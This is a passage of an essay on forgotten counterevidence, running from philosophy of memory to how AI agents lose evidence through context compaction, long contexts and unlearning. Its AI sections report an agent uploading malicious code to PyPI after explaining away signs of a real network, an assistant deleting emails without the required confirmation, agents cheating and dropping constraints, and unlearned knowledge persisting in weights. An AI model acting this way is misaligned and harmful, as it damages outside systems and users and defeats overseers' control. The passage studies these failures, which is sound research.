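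Senor replies that a defeater still counts against a belief after it is forgotten, just as forgotten evidence still supports one. He believes that Lincoln was killed in Ford's Theatre and no longer knows which teacher or book told him so, but he argues that the belief is still justified because it was justified when he formed it. By the same reasoning, Nora's belief is still unjustified. Senor compares her to a man who has exactly $25,000, buys a car at that price and dodges the $2,500 sales tax. If the city repeals the tax two months later, the man would be entitled to make the same purchase now, but that doesn't make his original purchase legitimate.

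The comparison is only partly convincing. The car buyer knows what he owes and could still pay it, whereas Nora cannot find out that anything is wrong with her belief. Her "debt" was also a groundless prejudice, which seems to explain much of the appeal of Lackey's verdict. If Calvin had been a habitual liar and Nora had forgotten a sound warning about him, few people would say that she now knew what he had told her. If Tony really is a gangster, Gloria's case is closer to this version of Nora's.

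Lackey has also questioned whether forgetting evidence and forgetting defeaters must have matching effects. Someone who knows she is generally a careful believer has a reason to trust a belief whose origin she can't recall, whether she forgot evidence for it or a defeater. This argument would help a careful person who had one lapse, but it helps Gloria less unless she has forgotten that she hasn't been careful about Tony at all.

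Senor also replies that even if Lackey is right about her cases, they don't show that memory creates justification. He distinguishes prima facie justification, which is enough as long as nothing defeats it, from justification all things considered. A museum visitor who sees a red parchment has prima facie justification for believing that it is red. If she then reads a sign saying that the parchment is under a red light, she loses her overall justification, even if the sign is left over from last week's exhibit. Nora had prima facie justification from the day Calvin spoke to her, so forgetting at most removed what defeated it. Tooming and Miyazono, in *Prospects for epistemic generationism about memory*, agree that a case must meet demanding conditions before memory counts as a source of justification in its own right. They look for such cases instead in how people's memories fill in missing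 parts of an event.

This seems right, and it describes Gloria well, since C+ gave her prima facie justification all along. But it doesn't settle whether she is now justified overall. That depends on whether a defeater she has lost can still defeat her justification.

### A retraction she can't use

Senor's parallel between defeaters and evidence depends on the assumption that forgotten evidence continues to justify beliefs. *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory* (Frise, 2017) argues against a widely held version of that assumption, which is that a belief formed with justification keeps at least some of that justification for as long as it stays in memory.

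In one of his cases, Brown learned something years ago from a textbook called *United States History* and has since forgotten how she learned it. Today she discovers that this book is mostly false. If the discovery destroys her justification, she has no way of noticing the loss, while a twin who learned the same fact from a different book keeps hers, even though neither woman can see any connection between the discovery and the belief. If Brown's justification survives, it does so only because she has forgotten her source. Anyone who accepts that result can no longer object that ignorance shouldn't make a belief more reasonable, which was the main objection to excusing people for defeaters they have forgotten.

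Forgotten defeaters raise a similar problem. Suppose the newspaper prints a correction saying that it confused Tony's uncle with another man of the same name. Gloria reads it but has no memory of the original article. If C− had been defeating her belief the whole time, the correction should now restore much of her justification. But it would be strange if a paragraph that meant nothing to her made her trust in Tony more reasonable.

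In another of Frise's cases, three men hold the same well-founded belief, and someone asks each of them about it. One recalls the answer vividly, one recalls it dimly, and one, Black, cannot recall it at all. The man with the dim memory seems less justified than the man with the vivid one. But if Black's failure to recall makes no difference to the justification he has preserved, he is as justified as the man with the vivid memory, and so more justified than the man with the dim one. The natural solution is that justification depends partly on how easily a person can recall something. This is close to the present-state theory that Conee and Feldman prefer, on which stored beliefs are justified by a disposition to recall them. It also suggests that a half-remembered headline should count against p to some extent.

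Frise's remaining case is a man who comes into existence at noon with the same mind as someone who has lived a normal life. He has done nothing wrong, so his beliefs seem as justified as the other man's, but he has no past that could have justified them. A reliabilist may not share this intuition, and the case is rather far from ordinary life. The case of Brown is more damaging, because everybody has beliefs whose source they can no longer name.

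These arguments make it harder to argue that Gloria's belief must be unreasonable on the grounds that memory preserves whatever status a belief once had, but they don't prove that her belief is reasonable.

### What criticism would achieve

In *Forget and Forgive*, Dogramaci observes that many philosophers on both sides of this dispute offer little more than a strong intuition. He tries to make progress by asking what people gain from calling one another's beliefs irrational.

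His example is Joe, a coffee addict who decides that coffee is good for him because he wants it to be. Joe knows at the time that this is wishful thinking, but he later forgets how he came to believe it. If his belief is now rational, forgetting has laundered it, turning an irrational belief into a rational one. If it is still irrational, he has no reason to change his mind, and changing it for no reason would also be irrational. Even new evidence against coffee might not make his belief rational, because he would weigh it against a starting opinion that was too favourable.

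On Dogramaci's account, we criticise beliefs as irrational to correct bad habits of thought, which helps to keep what people tell each other reliable. Criticising Joe's surviving belief would not correct his habits. He can't connect it with wishful thinking, because he doesn't remember any. If we tell him where the belief came from, he already has a reason to drop it, and calling it irrational adds nothing. If we want to discourage other people, we can criticise the original wishful thinking. Dogramaci concludes that the word "irrational" doesn't apply to what Joe believes now.

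The last step is the weakest. A criticism can be useless and still be true, as when someone points out a mistake in a dead man's arithmetic. Dogramaci acknowledges that his argument is not a deduction. He thinks the simplest hypothesis is that our words apply where using them serves their purpose, but his conclusion depends too heavily on this hypothesis about language.

He is more persuasive when he separates laundering a belief from the belief that results. We can criticise Joe for forgetting his wishful thinking and deny that he *knows* coffee is healthy, even if it is, while accepting that his present opinion is rational. The same distinction lets us blame Gloria for losing the evidence by repeatedly pushing the headline away, without also blaming her for her present belief, which may be reasonable.

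Dogramaci describes Joe's forgetting as complete. If Gloria's is only a retrieval failure, criticism could still help. A friend who says "You have no idea what he does all night!" might prompt Gloria to recall the headline, which would be impossible if the memory were gone. So if we accept Dogramaci's account of what criticism is for, we have a reason to treat retrieval failure differently from complete forgetting.

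We would also need to know which kind of loss it was. Dogramaci imagines a woman called Sneaky who formed the same belief as Joe in the same way, remembers doing so, and pretends that she doesn't. He thinks we should criticise both when we can't tell them apart, and only Sneaky when we can. Gloria's friends can seldom tell whether she has forgotten the headline or would rather not discuss it, so they would usually be justified in criticising her.

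### Resolving not to listen

So far Gloria has needed an excuse. In a lecture in 1972, Saul Kripke presented a puzzle that seems to give her a positive reason to look away. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes his premises from the version he published in 2011. Suppose that Tony really is a decent man, and that Gloria knows this before she ever opens the newspaper. We can then adapt the argument as follows:

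1. If p is true, any evidence against p is misleading, meaning that it leads to a false conclusion.
2. Gloria knows that p, and she knows step 1, so she can come to know that any evidence against p is misleading.
3. If someone knows that a kind of action will have a result that she wants above all to avoid, she should resolve now not to act in that way.
4. Being swayed by evidence against p would make Gloria lose a true belief or gain a false one, which is what she wants above all to avoid.
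5. So she should resolve now not to be influenced by any evidence against p.

Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion seems to be that people should keep a closed mind about everything they know. Gilbert Harman's answer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, is that getting new evidence can change what a person knows. Before Gloria reads the headline, she knows that any evidence against Tony is misleading. After she reads it, she may no longer know that Tony is decent. In that case she also no longer knows that the headline is misleading, so her earlier knowledge doesn't entitle her to dismiss it.

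Kripke replied that he was talking about a resolution made in advance. If Gloria cancels the newspaper while she still knows that p, she never gets the evidence that would destroy her knowledge. Harman's answer also doesn't cover weak evidence. Someone who knows that a coin is fair may still know it after a long run of heads, but she would be dogmatic to ignore the run altogether. Tony's odd hours were perhaps evidence of this kind before the headline made them significant.

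*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* accepts the conclusion. It defends ignoring evidence against what one knows, at least for someone who cares above all about having true beliefs. It also distinguishes two senses of "should". If a cup in front of a dying woman contains a cure, in one sense she should drink it, even if she has no idea what is in it. In the same sense, Gloria should ignore the headline if Tony is decent.

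But this argument is little use to her, because it assumes she knows that Tony is decent. If he is a gangster, she never knew he was decent, however sure she felt, and the same resolution would protect a false belief. Whether she should have looked away therefore depends on whether Tony is a gangster, which she was trying not to find out.

Suppose that Tony is innocent and the headline was a mistake. Gloria knew that p, lost this knowledge when she read the paper, as Harman says she could, and has since forgotten what she read. Lackey's treatment of Nora suggests that Gloria knows that p again, and Senor's suggests that she doesn't. There is another reason to side with Senor, even if forgotten defeaters no longer count against a belief. Gloria would have suppressed an accurate headline just as eagerly as a mistaken one, and would now trust Tony either way. If she is right about him, it is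 partly by luck, and most philosophers think that being right by luck isn't knowledge. Forgetting may therefore make her belief reasonable again without making it knowledge.

She could also lose knowledge merely because she might have forgotten something. In an example from *Epistemic Paradoxes*, a professor announces a surprise test for either Wednesday or Friday. If the test is on Wednesday, a drug will wipe out the students' memory of it five minutes after class, and they will fill the gap with a false memory. Wednesday's class ends without a test, so for a few minutes the students know that the test will be on Friday. Nobody has drugged them and their memories are accurate, but ten minutes after class they no longer know this, because things would seem the same to them if they had taken the test and forgotten it.

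Gloria is in a similar position if she realises that she tends to push away bad news about Tony. A present-state theorist can then say that her habit matters, because her knowledge of it is part of her current state of mind. That knowledge would count against her trust in Tony even if there had never been a headline.

### What an empty memory is worth

How much a person should allow for counterevidence she may have forgotten is a question about probability. The economists Bénabou and Tirole answered it in 2002 in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*. In their model, a person may or may not receive bad news. She later searches her memory, knowing that she tends to forget such news. She may have forgotten bad news, but she never remembers any that she didn't receive.

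Let q be the prior chance that there was no bad news, and λ the chance that she would remember it if there was. She can find nothing in two ways. There may have been nothing to find, which has probability q. Or there was bad news and she has lost it, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − λ). The chance that there was none, given that she finds none, is the first of these divided by their sum:

P(no bad news, given that she finds none) = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − λ))

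Suppose that, of 100 wives like Gloria, half once read something damning about their husbands, so that q = 0.5, and that a wife should be 90 per cent confident in her husband if she read nothing damning and 20 per cent confident if she did. A wife who finds nothing should then have a confidence equal to the average of these two figures, weighted by the probability of each case.

| Chance of remembering bad news (λ) | Wives who find nothing | Chance that there was none | Reasonable confidence in the husband |
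|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 83% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 90 | 56% | 59% |
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 55% |

At the bottom of the table, a wife who always forgets bad news learns nothing at all from the search.

Knowing that you have a poor memory for bad news therefore limits self-deception. If λ is 0.2 and Gloria knows it, forgetting the headline can't raise her confidence to 90 per cent. But she still reaches 59 per cent, when the evidence she once had would have left her at 20. This is because she can't tell whether she has forgotten bad news this time, and most wives who remember none had none to forget. Those wives ought to be 90 per cent confident, but they stop at 59 because they can't trust their own memories. Bénabou and Tirole describe this as self-doubt spoiling good news.

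For this to work, Gloria must also forget that she forgot. If she remembered working hard to put something out of her mind, she could infer that there was something she wanted to forget. Bénabou and Tirole allow that she may remember what she did without being able to tell why. Their example is drinking wine, which a person may do to forget or because she likes it. Gloria may remember watching a lot of television that spring, but people do that for many reasons.

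Knowing that one suppresses bad news can even encourage the habit. Bénabou and Tirole mainly consider people who put off difficult work and would work harder if they thought better of their own abilities. Such a person has a reason to hide bad news from her later self, but also a reason to be honest, since overconfidence would lead her to take on projects she should leave alone. That danger is smaller if her later self doubts that having no memory of bad news means there was none, so she has less reason to be honest than if her later self trusted her memory. For people with middling willpower, the model therefore allows complete honesty, complete suppression and a mixture of the two as stable habits, and two people with the same character could settle into opposite ones.

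All this assumes that people know roughly how selective their memories are, and they may not. If Gloria's λ is 0.2 but she thinks it is 0.8, she will be 78 per cent confident when she should be 59 per cent confident. She could easily make this mistake, because she can recall the times she faced bad news but not the times she forgot it. Amelio and Zimmermann describe a later model, by Fudenberg and colleagues, in which people take what they remember to be everything that happened, so a person with a flattering memory keeps too high an opinion of herself in the long run. In another model, by Chew and colleagues, people can also invent good news, so Gloria would have to doubt some of what she remembers.

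Bénabou and Tirole treat lost memories and avoided ones alike, and use "memory" and "awareness" interchangeably. That is reasonable for a single search, where all that matters is λ, the chance that bad news would have turned up. But the difference matters if the reasoner searches again. If she merely failed to retrieve the bad news, a longer search with better cues raises λ, so finding nothing is stronger evidence that there was no bad news, but if the memory was erased, more thinking won't recover it.

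It can also matter whether Gloria caused the loss. A wife with a generally poor memory loses good and bad news alike, so if she remembers last spring in detail and finds nothing troubling, that is reassuring. Gloria's loss was selective, so she may remember every kind thing Tony did last spring and still have almost no evidence about whether there was a headline.

Gloria would do better to check outside records. Bénabou and Tirole open their paper with a remark by Charles Darwin, who immediately wrote down any fact that went against his results because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than welcome ones. Gloria took no notes, but she could spend an afternoon reading last spring's newspapers at the library. She is unlikely to do so, though, unless she already suspects there is something to find.

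## Where AI systems lose evidence: context, stored notes and weights

Darwin wrote down facts that went against his conclusions because he didn't trust himself to remember them. An AI agent often has a better record than his, a complete log of what it has read and done, but it can still act as if such a fact did not exist. In the earlier example of an agent whose log contains a failed software test, p is the claim that the program works, C+ is the tests that passed and C− is the one that failed. The important questions are where the failure is recorded and whether that record affects what the agent does next.

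### Three places for a failed test

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces more tokens. Its context is the sequence it takes in at one step. An agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as running a test, and adds the results to the next context. C− therefore starts out as text in the context.

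Evidence may also exist outside the context, in the agent's notes, in files or in a saved transcript. This text has no effect on the model until the agent copies some of it back into the context. The third place is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and determine how the model responds to any context. They hold general knowledge, such as how Python handles a missing file. They normally stay fixed while an agent works, so they contain no record of a test that failed this morning.

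A diary is a good comparison for an AI system's stored files. The context is only loosely like what a person has in mind, because Gloria can think of only a few things at once, while some models can take in a million tokens. The weights are also only loosely like Gloria's long-term memory, which keeps recording new events while the weights do not. Non-access has no clear counterpart within the context, since all the text there is input to the next step.

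Lynch's test of belief applies fairly well to AI systems. If the model answers that the program works when the question comes up, and acts accordingly, we can say for convenience that the agent believes p, without implying that it has any conviction. Similarly, "the agent forgot the failure" means only that C− was once in the context and has no effect now that it is relevant.

### What happens when the window fills

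Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe how compaction works in popular coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The process is roughly as follows:

1. The history grows with every message, response and test result until it nears the window's limit. An agent might act at 95 per cent, for example.
2. Something shorter replaces the history. Many agents ask the model for a summary. Others select, for instance by keeping the latest messages and dropping old test output.
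3. The agent continues from the shorter version and adds new events to it.
4. When the window fills again, the agent compacts again. The new summary is based partly on the old summary, not on the events that the old one described.
5. The original history is either deleted or kept on disk, where the agent may or may not be able to search it.

In their example, a user asks Codex to fix an error in a file. The model reads the file, changes line 42 and runs the tests. The test output is long enough to trigger compaction. If the summary keeps the decision about line 42 but drops the test failures, the model continues with C+ but without C−.

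The agent could avoid step 4 by making a fresh summary from the full history each time, but this would be too slow and expensive to do for every question. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, at the prices and speed of Claude Fable 5, summarizing 800,000 tokens of history in 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes.

Errors can therefore pass from one summary to the next. Min and Chen (2026) point out in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* that a summary also mixes tool outputs with plans and interpretations that the summarising model added, and that the agent can't tell them apart afterwards. So compaction can add spurious evidence for p as well as remove evidence against it.

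After compaction, the failed test may be in one of three conditions:

| Condition of the record | Nearest human case | What could bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| In the context, but without effect | Retrieval failure | A clearer question, or a better position in the text |
| On disk, but not looked up | An unopened diary | A search |
| No copy anywhere | Erasure | Nothing, though the agent could run the test again |

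The case in the last row is easier to establish for an agent than for a person, because an engineer can check whether any copy of a log remains, while nobody can yet prove that a memory has left a brain.

The outcome in the middle row depends on whether the agent searches. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, contrast summarizing, which requires predicting what the agent will need, with mechanical methods that shorten the record by fixed rules and let the agent look up the rest later. The mechanical methods don't require that prediction, but an agent that doesn't know what is missing has little reason to look for it. Gloria has the same problem with the newspapers in the library.

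Software can help by telling the agent about the gap. Claude Code tells the model that its summary may be out of date and where to find the full transcript. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an experimental Codex option that keeps notes across context windows and leaves earlier windows searchable. The agent can then recover a failed test missing from its notes, provided it thinks to search for it.

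### How much a summary has to keep

Tirmazi and colleagues treat compaction as a game with two functions. A condenser turns the history into a message of limited length before it sees the question, and an interpreter then has to answer the question from the message alone. This has the same structure as a standard problem in computer science, in which Alice knows some facts, Bob has a question she hasn't seen, and she may send him one message.

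Their main theorem is that the shortest summary that can answer a set of questions within a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob do so. This holds because any condenser can serve as Alice's strategy and any interpreter as Bob's, and vice versa, with the same errors. The theorem is useful because mathematicians have already worked out the shortest message for many kinds of question.

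Suppose an agent has run 1,000 numbered tests, exactly 10 of which failed, and may later need to say whether any particular test passed. To answer without error, the summary must distinguish every possible set of ten failures:

log₂(1000 choose 10) ≈ 78 bits

That is about as much as ten characters of ordinary text. If 500 of the tests had failed, it would need about 995 bits. So the theorem is no excuse for an agent that loses a handful of failures, because there was plenty of room for them. Summarising is still difficult because the summary is written before the questions arrive, and it also has to include the user's wishes, the file names and everything else that might matter.

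Sometimes no short summary is enough. Suppose an agent lists the outside software packages a project uses, and the user may later ask whether any of them is on a list of vulnerable packages. Tirmazi and colleagues show that being able to answer correctly for any such list takes about as much space as storing the full list of the project's packages.

Selecting items can provably take more space than rewriting them. If there are 1,024 possible items of ten bits each, an agent that can only keep or drop items needs room for 10,240 bits to be sure of preserving any combination. An agent that can rewrite the items as a checklist, with one bit per item, needs only 1,024 bits.

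The lower limits apply to any model, however capable, but a real model may not write the best possible summary. The theorem covers only one compaction. Further compactions can only lose more information, and how quickly the errors grow is an open problem. The theorem also assumes that the answer comes from the summary alone, so it does not limit an agent that can search its old logs.

To see how close a real system comes to the limit, Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 web addresses into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and had Anthropic's compaction service shorten it. They stated in the instructions that the only questions would be whether a given address was on the list. Over three runs, the model answered 50.5, 53.5 and 55.5 per cent of the questions wrongly, no better than guessing. A Bloom filter of the same size, a compact data structure designed for this purpose, would have been wrong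 about a third of the time. With the full list in its context, the model was wrong only 2 per cent of the time, so compaction caused the loss.

The summaries described the list in general terms (fake PayPal pages, a lot about Montreal and hockey) and included a warning that many answers would be wrong. In one run, the model was then asked about addresses that were on the list, and for 97 per cent of them it answered that it had not listed them. Gloria similarly took her empty memory at face value. The test is artificial, since few tasks require an agent to remember thousands of arbitrary strings, and it covers one service at one time. But it shows that a model can identify exactly what it will need to remember and still keep almost none of it.

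### Text that is present but has no effect

Models often don't use everything in their context equally well, and they get worse at it as the context grows, which engineers call "context rot". So keeping everything in the context doesn't reliably prevent these losses.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models answering questions about documents in contexts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The longer context reduced accuracy by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Three versions of Meta's Llama lost more than 25 points, and one model lost none. Much of the decline came from models inventing answers about things that were not in the documents.

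The position of the evidence also matters. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses among answers instead of writing text, alongside ordinary language models. All of them used evidence worst when it was near the middle of the context. Format can matter even more. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), every model had nearly perfect recall up to 64,000 tokens, but at 128,000 Claude Haiku recalled 38 per cent of the facts from plain text and 82 to 87 per cent from the other three formats. Changing the format works rather like giving a person a better cue, because the facts were in the context all along.

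A long input can make a language model's answers worse even when the model can still retrieve the relevant passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting irrelevant text between a problem and the question about it. With 30,000 tokens of input, a small Llama model could still reproduce 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy was 24.2 per cent lower than with short inputs. Blank spaces also hurt performance. In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 blank spaces, a model correctly gave x2 as 100, then answered that x3 couldn't be found because the value of x2 was missing.

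However, Du and colleagues tested recitation and problem-solving separately, so a model that could recite a problem when asked may still not have used all of it while solving it. This fits Elga and Rayo's table, in which the same information can be available for one task and not for another. Asking GPT-4o to recite the evidence just before answering improved its results on another benchmark by up to 4 per cent. The harm was also uneven. Blank space made no difference to GPT-4o's ability to add up variables, while Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice problems.

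Those models are now old, and newer ones are much better at finding information. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 per cent on a test of retrieving one of several similar items from between 512,000 and a million tokens, compared with 73.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But models may also need to connect the passages they find. Tran and Saparov (2026), in *GraphNIAH*, gave eight models descriptions of scientific papers and asked whether a chain of citations connected one paper to another. When the chain ran through 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than chance, mostly because they answered "no". The context contained every fact they needed, but they seem to have stopped searching too early. GPT-6 Astra was not tested and may do better.

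Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, found that web-search agents, too, often gave up or gave a wrong answer they were unsure of long before their context windows were full. On one set of hard questions, this happened in 58.2 per cent of GLM-4.7's attempts. Prompting the model to continue only lowered this to 57.8 per cent. Replacing the history with a summary whenever it reached 32,000 tokens cut the figure to 1.4 per cent and raised accuracy from 33.8 to 49.0 per cent.

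Here the agent did better after losing evidence. A long record of failed searches is some reason to think a question has no findable answer, and Xia and colleagues found that models were more likely to give up as failed searches accumulated. But much of the improvement in the first figure came from replacing one kind of failure with another, since 41.6 per cent of the attempts with summaries ended without any answer.

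### Whether unlearning removes knowledge

Developers sometimes want to remove something a model learned in training, such as how to make a biological weapon. Retraining from scratch is expensive, so they use "unlearning", a further round of training meant to do this. If the model then stops answering questions on the subject, the knowledge may be gone, or the model may still have it but no longer produce it.

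In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. They then tested the models on other facts from the set, which nobody could have guessed from the first ones. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

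This is better evidence than the savings Ebbinghaus found when he relearned old material, because the retraining did not include the tested answers. It is closer to the experiment in which a reminder restored rats' memory of an escape platform's location but could not teach them a new one.

Another test involves no retraining. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues rounded the weights of unlearned models to lower precision, a routine way of making models cheaper to run. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the model retained an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83 per cent after it. Rounding can't teach a model anything, so relearning doesn't explain the result.

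Removal may still be possible despite these findings. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) found that training a fresh model to imitate an unlearned one copies its behaviour but leaves out much of its hidden knowledge. Developers can also keep knowledge out from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data, and the resulting models resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of further training. Filtering only kept the information out of the weights, however, and the models could still use it when it appeared in the context.

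Showing that knowledge has been erased from a model's weights is nearly as hard as showing that it has been erased from a brain. Researchers can copy a model and try as many cues as they like without altering the original, which is a large advantage over working with patients. But a method they haven't tried might still recover the knowledge.

### Evidence noticed and explained away

A model can also take in C−, comment on it and dismiss it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

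In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a package containing malicious code to PyPI, a public library that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Earlier, the model had noted that the site's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step, it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. When security scanners later installed the package, the model treated the scanners as part of the exercise.

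Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement at only 1 per cent of its steps. At 72 per cent it described the output as part of the simulation, and at the rest it did not address whether the system was real.

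The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The copies had to give a verdict, whereas the original model commented only when it happened to. The original had also read instructions saying it was offline, which gave it some reason to interpret the same output differently. But that reason should have weakened as contrary signs accumulated, and the model never tested systematically whether its surroundings were real.

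In Lynch's terms, this is fight rather than flight, because the evidence was in the context and the model discussed it. Sid could similarly list Roz's refusals while taking them for flirtation. In another incident, an internal research model deciding whether the internet was simulated labelled 31 per cent of the evidence as real, while a copy shown the pieces separately labelled 66 per cent as real. Every time the model was asked about this later, it reported at least some bias.

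The model's recent activity seems to have been part of the cause. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident and added a reminder to stay within the assigned systems, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing in its context. If the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped only 40 per cent of the time, although the reminder was still in its context.

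Compaction also changed the model's answers, but not in a consistent direction. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that possibility was mostly between 5 and 25 per cent before the first compaction, close to zero after it, and about 40 per cent just after the second. This may be because the first summary described the simulation as a settled fact and the second did not, but that is a guess.

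Anthropic first reported that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Researchers altered the record just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, to make the signs of a real system clearer. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. When a single line stated that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. "It believed it was in a simulation" is therefore a fair summary of what the model wrote, but it does not reliably show how much evidence would stop the model.

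## What AI agents drop when their context is shortened

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, told an AI assistant called OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting, but it rapidly deleted emails from her inbox without doing so. The incident led Wang, Zhang and colleagues to test whether compaction, which replaces an agent's context with a summary, could cause this behaviour (*Lost in Context Compaction*, 2026). They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to look through a mailbox and suggest what to delete, but "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it and sent the agent a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletions.

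In 100 sessions, the agent deleted no emails before compaction but deleted some in 30 sessions afterwards. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37 per cent) and 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8 per cent). When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction therefore caused many of the deletions but not all, since the agent had just read it in those 13 sessions.

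Wang and colleagues then placed 15 such constraints in long records of chats, tool use and web research. On average, the compaction methods they tested kept 17 per cent of them. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7 and 98 per cent, depending on the setting. Shorter histories helped a lot, and insistent wording helped a little.

These conditions were harsh. The chat records, for example, joined over a hundred separate conversations, and the constraint usually appeared once, at the start. Agents working for real users seem to do better, although what they lose follows a pattern.

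### Good scores and missing rules

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, varied how long a coding agent's history could grow before the agent compacted it, from 160,000 tokens to 380,000. The agent had to reproduce machine-learning papers, rebuild existing programs from scratch and train small language models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can take in about a million tokens, scored about the same at every setting, although GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at 160,000 tokens and twice at 380,000. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early compaction, and its score for reproducing papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38.

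Compaction can lose important instructions. The program-rebuilding task came with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write your own implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the prompt for the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The number varied greatly by model, averaging 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The omissions didn't cause the agents to start cheating, because those that cheated had begun before the first compaction.

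Salle and colleagues also examined 44 coding sessions in which real users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries kept 81 per cent of the constraints. They dropped only 6.2 per cent of the descriptions of what to build, but 35.9 per cent of the instructions on how to work and 36.8 per cent of the instructions on what to leave alone.

The scores probably held up because the agent's work was still on disk. An agent can reread its code to see what it was building, but the code doesn't show that the user asked it not to touch a certain folder. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that an agent can get again by querying its environment from information that exists only in its history. Agents made more queries when they lost the first kind, but carried on without the second kind, which queries couldn't recover.

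An agent can reproduce some counterevidence but not all of it. If a summary omits a failed test, the agent may run the test again. If the program crashed once overnight and nobody knows why, the log may be the only evidence of the crash.

Salle and colleagues tried saving the full history to a file before each compaction and stating in the summary where to find it. No information was lost, but the file brought no consistent benefit. On the papers, the two models with large context windows scored about the same as without it, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

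This resembles what Tulving and Pearlstone called a memory that is available but not accessible, because the agent has no cue that the file contains something it needs. The comparison is limited, though, because the two larger models may have lost little that affected their scores. The file would then have had little to restore, and their scores could have stayed flat whether or not they opened it.

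### Seven compactions

Suppose each compaction has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a failed test in the summary. If the chances are independent, the chance that the failure survives seven compactions is:

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

So the failure is slightly more likely to have been dropped than kept, even though each summary was fairly reliable. For it to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving all seven summaries, each one would have to keep it 98.5 per cent of the time.

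Assuming independence probably exaggerates the loss. Some failures are much more noticeable than others, and those that survive the first summary are likely to be the noticeable ones. In the extreme case, nine failures in ten survive every compaction and the tenth is dropped at the first, so 90 per cent remain after seven compactions.

The rules against cheating fall between these extremes. About 69 per cent of them survived the first compaction. If each later compaction had independently dropped rules at the same rate, under 3 per cent would have remained after ten. The tenth summary still contained 36 per cent, partly because some models kept far more of the rules than others.

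*KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for the persistence of incorrect claims as an agent repeatedly rewrites its memory. If a summary wrongly records that all the tests passed, later summaries may repeat the error after the test output that would correct it is no longer in the context.

### Claims that lose their limits

A note may also keep a claim but lose the limits on how the agent may use it. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this "authority collapse". Suppose an agent's notes contain the sentence "The user lives in Seattle". The agent may update the user's profile if she said this herself, but should ask her first if someone else reported it.

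Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of histories that differed only in where such a claim came from. Seven models each wrote notes on these histories under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory software. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, some notes gave a claim more authority than its source had. The other combination avoided this error only by leaving out every claim the user had not authorised.

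On average the notes omitted 74.0 per cent of the unauthorised claims, kept 17.8 per cent without their limits and kept only 8.2 per cent with them. The researchers then gave agents notes that didn't mention the source, along with a task that called for using the claim. The agents acted on it in 50.3 per cent of the cases where they shouldn't have and 49.4 per cent of those where they should. The notes were the same in both kinds of case, so the agents had little basis for telling them apart.

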